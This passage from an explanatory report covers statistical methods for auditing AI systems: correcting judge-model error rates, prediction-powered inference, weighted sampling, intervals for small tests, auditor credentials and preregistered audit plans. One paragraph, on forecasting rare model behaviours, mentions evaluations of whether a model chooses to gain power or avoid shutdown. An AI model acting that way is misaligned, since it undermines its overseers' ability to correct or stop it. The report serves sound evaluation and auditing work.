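With the numbers above, this is (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. Epidemiologists have used this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it for judge models and adds a confidence interval.

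The result depends heavily on w when the harm is rare. The table applies the correction to the same 1,899 flags with different assumptions:

| Assumed s | Assumed w | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 0.100% |
| 70% | 0.10% | 0.129% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.156% |
| 90% | 0.15% | 0.044% |
| 90% | 0.20% | Below zero |

To measure a wrong-flag rate w of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to label about 96,000 harmless conversations. With only 1,000, the auditor would have a 37% chance of finding no wrong flags. The auditor might then set w to zero and estimate a harm rate of 0.21%, which is worse than the uncorrected estimate.

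Impossible results also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge model to check whether AI recommendations came from a given catalog. For a film catalog, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labeled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The value of s matters more when a judge misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations and has few false alarms, the true rate is about 50%. Defects could also be common even if the judge flagged almost nothing.

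The checks on Anthropic's judge don't provide the error rates this correction needs. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's rating, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. But a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe ones. Before the judge rated anything, a cheaper model screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant. It kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems or risk factors. The study's 95% interval for actual reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, is about as wide as sampling error alone would make it, so it probably doesn't account for mistakes by the judge or the screening model.

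### When the judge treats groups or models differently

A judge's errors can create a false gap between groups. Suppose 0.1% of conversations in both English and Spanish are risky, and the judge catches 90% of those in each language. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations in English but 0.3% in Spanish, it will flag 0.19% of all English conversations and 0.39% of all Spanish ones. Spanish speakers would seem to have risky conversations about twice as often. To correct for this, the auditor needs the judge's error rates for each language, which means labeling enough conversations in both.

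The same applies to comparisons between an old model and a new one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when an auditor measures a judge's error rates on one model and reuses them for another. Any difference between the judge's error rates on the two models has a larger effect when s − w is small, because the correction divides by it. On biology questions, one judge had an s − w of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one of the two subjects he studied in detail, reusing error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

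A developer that reports a 65% improvement should therefore have people label replies from both versions. For example, the new model may phrase bad advice more politely, and a judge tested only on the old model's replies could miss it.

### Correcting the judge with a random sample

An auditor can avoid estimating s and w by measuring the judge's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the method:

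1. Run the judge on all N conversations.
2. Have people label a random sample of n conversations, and run the judge on those too.
3. Subtract the judge's average error in the sample from its overall rate.

If j is the judge's label and y is the person's label, each either 0 or 1, the estimate is:

estimate = (average of j over all N) − (average of j − y over the n labeled)

The 95% confidence interval extends to each side by:

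1.96 × √(Var(j − y)/n + Var(j)/N)

Suppose a judge labels 12.5% of replies in 100,000 risky conversations as bad. Clinicians label a random 1,000 and find 100 bad replies. The judge flags 120 of the same 1,000, 80 of them bad and 40 acceptable, so it overstates the rate by 2 points. Subtracting those 2 points from 12.5% gives an estimate of 10.5%, give or take 1.5 points. The clinicians' labels alone would give 10%, give or take 1.9 points. Matching the narrower interval without the judge would take about 1,480 clinician labels.

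Even a very inaccurate judge doesn't bias the estimate, though it does widen the interval. If the judge flagged every reply, its rate would be 100% in both the full data and the sample, and the subtraction would leave the clinicians' rate.

The method depends on the labeled conversations being a random sample of the ones under study. Developers also can't use the same labels to tune the judge, because its errors in the sample would be unusually small. People should label without seeing the judge's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labeling form displayed the verdict, which may have pulled people toward agreeing with it. The method corrects the judge only to match human labels, so it can't fix labels that fail to capture the harm.

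The judge reduces the number of human labels needed only if its errors vary less than the outcome itself. When a harm is rare, even an accurate judge may not meet this condition. In the million conversations, the detector makes more mistakes (1,099) than there are real cases (1,000). The table uses variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to show the uncertainty around the true rate of 0.1% if people label 100,000 random conversations. It assumes the judge has labeled so many more conversations that its sampling error is negligible.

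| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.020 |
| Correction with s and w | ±0.023 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.021 |
| PPI++ | ±0.015 |

The last method, from *PPI++* (2023), weights the judge's labels by how informative they are. Here the best weight is about 0.47, because 47% of flagged conversations are real cases and almost none of the unflagged ones are. An auditor using this method needs 43% fewer human labels than one who ignores the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no method can be more precise without further assumptions.

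The interval can be badly wrong when the labeled sample is small. If people label only 1,000 of the million conversations, there is a one in three chance that they agree with the detector on all of them. The standard formula then makes no correction and gives a narrow interval of 0.18% to 0.20%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide methods that don't rely on large samples, but their intervals would be wide with so few cases.

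### Measuring a gap with 416 labeled patients

Health researchers have applied a related idea to differences between groups. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) used records from intensive care patients to audit a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries. Clinical experts can take up to 10 minutes to label one summary. The researchers had labels for 416 patients and none for another 26,925.

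For each group, they used the labeled patients to fit a formula that predicts the chance of depression from the model's score and facts such as age and insurance type. They then applied the formula to the unlabeled patients and calculated the model's error rates, counting someone with a 30% chance of depression as 0.3 of a patient with depression.

Using all the patients, the model's estimated accuracy was 9.0 percentage points higher for non-white patients than for white patients (95% interval 0.5 to 17.4). Using only the labeled patients, the estimated gap was 8.5 points (95% interval −0.6 to 17.6). Only the first result is statistically significant, but the evidence is almost the same in both cases. The study also checked seven measures for each of four characteristics, so one or two barely significant results could easily be due to chance.

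The gain in precision depended on the measure. The variance of the estimated racial gap in how often the model recognized depression fell by 64%, as if the researchers had labeled about 1,140 patients instead of 416. The variance of the estimated accuracy gap fell by only about 14%. Gao and Gronsbell prove that the method converges on the true gap even if the formula for predicting depression is wrong, but they can guarantee better precision only if the formula is right.

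About 100 of the 416 patients had depression. If depression had been as rare as the risky conversations in the example, the labeled sample would probably have included no cases to fit a model to.

### Choosing which conversations people read

Auditors can find more cases by having people read a larger share of the flagged conversations than of the unflagged ones. Suppose they label 500 of the 1,899 flagged conversations and find that 237 are risky. They also label 5,000 of the 998,101 unflagged ones and find one risky conversation the detector missed.

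The raw share, 238 out of 5,500, is 4.3%, or 43 times the true rate. To correct it, the auditor scales up each part separately:

1,899 × 237/500 + 998,101 × 1/5,000 ≈ 900 + 200 = 1,100

The estimated rate is 0.11%. This design is about as precise as a random sample eight times as large, because nearly all the labels in a random sample would go to harmless conversations.

Its weakness is that each missed case the auditor finds adds 200 to the estimate. If the auditor had found none, the estimate would have been 900, but by the rule of three there could still have been up to about 600 missed cases. Auditors can reduce this problem by reading more of the conversations that the detector almost flagged. They still need to read some of the rest, in case the detector misses a whole type of harm, such as distress expressed in slang it doesn't recognize.

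The weights work only if the auditor knows each conversation's chance of selection. That chance is unknown for conversations that users reported or that staff picked because they looked alarming. Auditors can use these conversations to find new kinds of harm, but not to estimate how common those harms are. The methods above need changes even when the chances are known. Gao and Gronsbell assume a simple random sample and leave other sampling designs to extensions.

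A sample of hard cases can also distort the correction that uses s and w. If all the harmless examples are borderline, the detector will wrongly flag a larger share of them than it would of harmless conversations in ordinary traffic, and the corrected rate will be too low.

### Intervals for small tests

Many tests of chatbots have only tens or hundreds of examples because experts have to write or label them. Researchers often calculate intervals for these tests with a formula that is reliable only for large samples:

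rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

If a chatbot gives no bad replies in 100 tests, this formula produces an interval from 0% to 0%. Another common method, resampling the results many times, gives the same interval because there are no bad replies to draw.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 examples per test, the formula's 95% intervals captured the true rate 92.5% of the time. The formula does much worse for rare harms. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 examples has a 37% chance of finding no harm, so the interval captures the true rate only about 63% of the time.

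They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, runs from 0% to 3.7% after 100 clean tests. A Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a prior assumption about which rates are plausible, runs from 0.03% to 3.6% if every rate from 0% to 100% is assumed equally likely. That assumption is a poor one for rare harms because the interval would exclude a true rate of 0.01%, even though such a rate would almost always produce 100 clean tests.

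Bowyer and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable, even with a standard adjustment, when a small test has several questions about the same text.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

A test of 1,000 questions can easily miss a failure that will occur after a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from near misses. A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary, so a question that gets a safe reply once may get a harmful one on the five-hundredth try. The researchers measure the chance of a harmful reply, p, for each question, either by asking it repeatedly or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

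They then look at how p rises among the riskiest questions. If one question in n has a chance of at least p, they assume that for large n:

−ln(p) = C / nᵏ

C and k are constants estimated from the ten riskiest questions in the test. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 questions has a p of 0.01%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a p of 0.1%. Then −ln(p) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln(p) by 0.75. At that rate, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 would have a p of about 0.6%, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about 2%.

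Harm can also be likely even when no single question is very risky. If each of 100,000 questions has a 0.001% chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In a separate test of whether a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, forecasts of the highest p were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

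Jones and colleagues assume that future questions will resemble the test questions. That is doubtful when people keep rewording a request until it works or bring the chatbot a new kind of problem. The forecasts also have no confidence intervals, although they depend on just ten questions. The largest extrapolation in the experiments was about a thousandfold, but a popular chatbot may answer millions of times as many questions as a test contains.

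Errors by the judge are another problem when a judge model labels the replies. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, every question would appear to have a p of at least 0.1%, and the forecast would mostly reflect the judge's mistakes. People would have to check the flagged replies to the riskiest questions before the auditor fits the curve, which is manageable when there are only ten such questions.

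## What auditors need to know to judge their own measurements

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a report on how New York City enforces Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

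The comptroller blamed the department's procedures. Department staff had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" but didn't use it, and they didn't consult the city's technology office about potential violations. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the department acknowledged its limited technical capability but didn't consistently ask that office for help deciding which tools the law covers.

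Some of the problems took no statistics to spot. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list failures in public posting and auditor independence as well as in audit quality, data and methods. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law.)

The 17 cases are potential violations, and several may involve the same company. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to fully investigate these cases, so the number of actual violations is still unknown. The 32 companies came from published research, so they don't show how common violations are among the city's employers.

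The city relies mainly on complaints to find violations, and it had received very few. When state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply.

Even a careful review of this kind checks only whether an audit meets the law's requirements, which don't include a confidence interval. So a reviewer could correctly approve an audit whose sample was too small to detect a serious disparity. The auditor has to recognize that problem before signing the report.

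### Questions to answer before signing

The table lists seven skills that the audits in earlier sections required. The last column is a rough guide to who can answer each question.

| Skill | Question to answer before signing | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the quantity | Which people, decision, period and comparison does this number describe? | Someone with a short course, after talking to the people who use the system |
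| Sampling and power | How large a gap could this audit have missed? | Someone with a short course if the cases are independent, otherwise a statistician |
| Missing data | How far could the people left out move the result? | Someone with a short course for simple bounds, a statistician for narrower ones |
| Validity | What could change this measurement besides the thing it is supposed to measure? | An expert in the field |
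| Selection | Whose outcomes does nobody see, and who decided that? | A statistician and an expert in the field, together |
| Repeated testing | How many tests did anyone run, including those left out of the report? | Someone with a short course can count them, but a statistician should design the correction |
| Reporting uncertainty | Which values can the data not rule out? | Someone with a short course |

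Several of these questions require more common sense than mathematics. An auditor who asked what the number measured would not have tested a hiring tool with randomly generated scores, as some did in New York. Auditors can report uncertainty in one sentence, such as "The impact ratio is 0.75, but the data is consistent with anything from 0.37 to 1.53", which is much more informative than the word "passed".

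Power shows where a short course stops being enough. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 chatbot conversations, 10 from each of 100 users, and finds that 20% contain bad advice. The usual formula gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way. But one user's conversations tend to resemble each other, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Statisticians adjust for this with:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

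Here n is the number of conversations, m is the number per user, and ρ measures how alike one user's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than conversations from different users) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 conversations provide as much information as about 270 independent ones (1,000 / 3.7), and the margin of error grows to about 4.8 points. The arithmetic is easy, but auditors have to notice that the conversations come in clusters, estimate ρ, and find another method if some users contribute far more conversations than others.

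Selection requires knowledge of both statistics and the field being audited. The New York bail studies could compare lenient and strict judges because the courts rotate judges through shifts. A statistician unaware of the rotation might have missed this method, which was the best available, and a court clerk probably wouldn't have seen that the rotation made it possible. Judging validity depends even more on knowing the field, because calculations on hospital records alone can't show which illnesses doctors missed.

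*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists statistics among the knowledge auditors need, along with AI, data science, software engineering, business processes, corporate governance and law. Few people have all these skills, but a team can divide the work if its members talk to each other before they choose a method. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that audit reports describe the auditors' expertise and experience, so that readers can judge whether they were qualified.

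Competent auditors can reach different verdicts, as two teams did on the facial-recognition software in Essex. But their reports contained enough detail for outsiders to examine why they disagreed.

### What auditors say they do

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), the best-known survey of AI auditors, is now several years old. It covered 152 people in the field, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Almost 80% of the auditors who answered a question about methods said they assessed accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness, and 74% said they looked at real-world outcomes. Only 7% used a standardized framework and set of tools.

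Outsiders could check very little of the auditors' work. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, but only seven provided any documentation and four linked to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Most said they examined combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together, but the researchers had too few examples to confirm this.

Auditors also lacked data, which training can't replace. About 40% said they needed access to the system's outputs or decisions but lacked it, and a similar share said the same about reports of harm after the system went into use. When all the respondents ranked 13 possible regulatory measures, they put a legal requirement for audits first and formal accreditation of auditors near the bottom.

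New York City then created a legal duty to audit with Local Law 144. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked under the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, reports that the project's team could find only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. The law evidently produced few public examples for auditors to learn from.

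More recent research suggests that the auditor's role is still poorly defined. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed documents on audits of AI within larger systems. The documents described more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor should be. In US aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in a named quality standard.

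These studies rely on what auditors report and what documents contain, so they don't show how well auditors understand statistics. An examiner could test this by giving 50 auditors the same artificial hiring records, with a known disparity and a known fault in the data, and counting how many find both. The examiner should also include a set of records with no disparity, to see how many auditors report one anyway.

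### What credentials and standards require

ISO (2025), the international standards body, published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. The standard sets requirements for organizations that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures with which a company controls its AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the clauses on auditors' competence. Each auditor needs:

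- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- recent supervised experience of auditing management systems, of at least ten days or three audits

The audit team must also collectively know about bias, data quality, impact assessment, and the methods of data science and machine learning. The clauses don't mention any of the statistical skills in the table above, such as power calculations or methods for missing data. "Data science" could cover them, but each certification body decides how deep that knowledge has to go, so a team might include an experienced statistician or nobody who knows how to tell a small disparity from chance.

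Some of the standard's other rules would help with outcome audits. A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, and it must refuse to start an audit if the client withholds information essential to the audit. The people who review the audit report must meet the same training and experience requirements as the auditors.

But the certificate covers the management system, and must state that the company isn't authorized to label its products as certified. A company could have excellent procedures for assessing risk and still use a hiring tool that selects women at half the rate of men. An auditor who checks procedures should notice if the company never measures selection rates, but noticing this is a different task from measuring the rates well.

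The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that the quality of existing certificates was hard to judge, and that no organization accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued one. It also said that nobody had established exactly which skills the work requires. Its examples of these skills are AI and machine learning, law, governance and standards. Statistics isn't among them, although the list is open-ended and the roadmap mentions data science as one route into the profession.

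The UK plans to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework before it certifies anyone, probably starting with auditing. It decided against certifying audit methods for now, partly because doing so might suggest that experts agree when they don't. Waiting to certify is sensible because a certificate based on weak methods would make weak audits look more reliable.

A group chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work on a skills framework in June 2026. techUK, a trade association taking part in the project, reported at the launch in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that there was still no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The framework could specify, for each type of audit, which calculations an auditor must be able to do and when to call in a statistician.

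Demand for auditors may grow faster than the profession. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who has only calculated impact ratios would be poorly prepared to judge a safety test that produced no failures.

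### How reasonable choices can produce a clean result

An auditor makes many choices before calculating anything, and several may be defensible. In this example, an employer used the same hiring tool all year but updated it in July:

| Whom the auditor counts | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied during the year | 80 of 200 | 58 of 200 | 0.73 |
| Only people who finished the video interview | 80 of 190 | 58 of 160 | 0.86 |
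| Only people who applied after the update | 40 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 0.83 |

The auditor could argue for excluding people who abandoned the interview, because the tool never scored them, or for excluding the old version, because it no longer matters. Either exclusion moves the result from below the four-fifths threshold to above it. But if a software fault made women give up, the second row leaves out the people it harmed. Examining the newer version alone is reasonable, but the third row uses only half the data, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 1.19.

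Chance gives an auditor further opportunities. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, a ratio of 0.75, and 100 men and 100 women apply each quarter. In any one quarter, the observed ratio has about a 37% chance of reaching 0.8. If the auditor can pick the best of four quarters, the chance that at least one reaches 0.8 is:

1 − (1 − 0.37)⁴ ≈ 0.84

An auditor who uses the whole year has about a 25% chance of a clean result. Being free to choose a quarter more than triples that chance for the same tool.

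Auditors can bias their results without being dishonest. An auditor who gets a ratio of 0.73 may look for mistakes in the data, find that some people never finished the interview, and remove them. The same auditor might never have looked if the ratio had been 0.86. Each correction may be reasonable, but the auditor makes corrections only when the result is bad.

The client's influence can bias an audit in the same direction. The auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed named cost and companies' reluctance to be audited as their two biggest barriers. An auditor who depends on reluctant clients has a reason to prefer whichever of two defensible methods is more favorable to the client. *Can AI be Auditable?* also warns of conflicts of interest when the same firm audits and advises a company. A critic of the system has the opposite incentive and could search the same records for the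 quarter with the worst ratio.

### Fixing the plan in advance

An auditor can limit these choices by writing down the method before seeing the results. For the hiring tool, a short plan might be:

1. Count everyone who applied from January to December, including people who abandoned the interview.
2. Compare women's selection rate with men's, and report the ratio with a 95% confidence interval.
3. If anyone's sex is missing, report bounds that cover every possibility.
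4. Test the result once, after the last decision of the year.
5. Conclude that the ratio meets the threshold only if the whole interval is above 0.8.
6. Report the results for finished interviews and for the updated version separately, whatever they show.

The auditor then files the plan with a regulator or a public registry that records the date. Readers can compare the published audit with the plan and see what changed.

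Hiring records usually exist before the audit begins, so the date on an analysis plan doesn't by itself prove that the auditor hadn't seen the results. The employer could first send the records without the column that shows whom the tool selected. The auditor would write and test the code, deposit the plan, and only then receive that column. Amsterdam's arrangement with reporters could work similarly if the reporters deposited their code before officials ran it.

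An auditor should depart from the plan when following it would make the audit worse, such as after discovering that a software fault duplicated hundreds of applications. The auditor should correct the error, disclose the correction, and publish the results with and without it. The auditor should also look into unexpected patterns, but test them on new data because they may be due to chance.

Writing a plan in advance also doesn't fix a bad measure. An auditor who had planned to compare a hospital's risk score with patients' costs would still have missed the bias in that score. An auditor who suspected that women were abandoning the interview could write a plan that excluded those women. Publishing the plan before the audit gives applicants, staff and outside experts a chance to object to such choices.

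A company could also commission three audits, each with its own plan, and publish only the most favorable one. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require companies to register every audit when they commission it and to report every result.

### How much would the answer change anyway?

Auditors often test a conclusion by changing something and repeating the analysis. The result is hard to interpret unless they know how much the conclusion would change if they reran the whole audit with nothing changed. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) measured both kinds of change.

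Each of these audits compared an ordinary model trained for accuracy with four methods that reduce bias by changing the training data or the model's decisions, then recommended one of the five. Tomar used US census survey data for four prediction tasks, including income and employment. Some of the methods need to know people's race and sex, so Tomar hid some or all of those labels and checked whether the audit still made the same recommendation.

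Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the full audit with every label present changed it in 53.8%. The 37.3% figure therefore does not by itself show that incomplete data makes such audits unreliable. If the audit had picked one of the five candidates at random, two runs would have disagreed 80% of the time.

Tomar asks auditors to publish this kind of baseline next to any figure on how often a recommendation changes. To get it, they keep all the available labels, rerun the audit with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), and count how often the recommendation changes. The excess is the rate of change when labels are hidden minus the rate for reruns, which here is 37.3 − 53.8 = −16.5 percentage points.

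The comparison has an important flaw, which Tomar acknowledges. The audit kept the same sample of people when it hid labels, but drew different people from the survey when it reran with a new seed. The 53.8% therefore includes sampling error as well as the randomness in the methods. A rerun on the same people would probably change the recommendation less often, and some of the results for hidden labels might then exceed this lower baseline.

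The study also hid race and sex labels only from the bias-reduction methods. It always used everyone's true labels to measure the results and choose the best method. An auditor in New York who doesn't know applicants' race can't do that. The 37.3% therefore doesn't show that missing labels have little effect on an impact ratio, and bounds are still the right tool for that problem.

Many of the changed recommendations made little practical difference. The rate at which recommendations changed between reruns drops from 37.3% to 18.1% if we count only cases where both audits preferred their chosen method by at least one percentage point. The rate also depended on the fairness measure, from 33.6% for equal selection rates to 66.7% for a measure that compares error rates and limits the loss of accuracy.

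The names of the methods affected the audit's recommendation. With all the labels hidden, two of the methods became identical to the ordinary model, and the audit broke ties alphabetically by method name. The recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, more often than between reruns. This rate fell to 43.7% once Tomar counted identical models as one.

The choice of which methods to include could also mislead. One method sets a different decision threshold for each group. When it narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it made results worse, by Tomar's measures, for some combination of race and sex in 94.2% of cases. The baseline, measured between reruns of the ordinary model, was 55.0%. But most of those cases had lost too much accuracy to be recommended. Among the 256 that qualified, the rate was 61.7%, and its 95% interval (53.5% to 70.1%) included the baseline. Tomar set the cut-offs for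 counting an improvement or a decline before running the analysis, so they could not have been chosen to suit the results.

The paper turns these lessons into nine items for an audit report:

- **What the audit compared:** the candidate methods, the rule for choosing among them, and any methods that gave identical predictions.
- **How to interpret the result:** the rerun baseline, how many labels were available, and whether some groups' labels were missing more often.
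- **Who bears the cost:** gaps for combined groups, accuracy for the worst-off group, and how often the identity of that group changes between runs.

Tomar knows of no existing standard that requires the check for identical methods, the rerun baseline or the last item on the list. Following the list takes little extra work because it requires no new demographic data and mostly uses results that the audit already produces. Tomar hasn't yet tested whether the list helps regulators and other readers.

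The rerun baseline is useful only where the audit involves some randomness. A selection rate calculated from fixed hiring records will be the same every time, so the auditor needs a confidence interval instead. A judge model may label the same conversation differently the second time, so a rerun would show how much of an apparent change comes from the judge. The baseline also has to come from the same kind of system. When Tomar switched to a different type of model, hiding labels changed the recommendation in 41.1% of comparisons instead of 37.3%, and Tomar advises auditors who switch to calculate a new baseline.

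An auditor can avoid the flaw in Tomar's comparison by running two baselines. For the first, the auditor reruns the method on the same people with a new random seed, to measure how much the method's randomness affects the recommendation. For the second, the auditor also draws a new sample, which shows how much the recommendation depends on who happened to be in the data.
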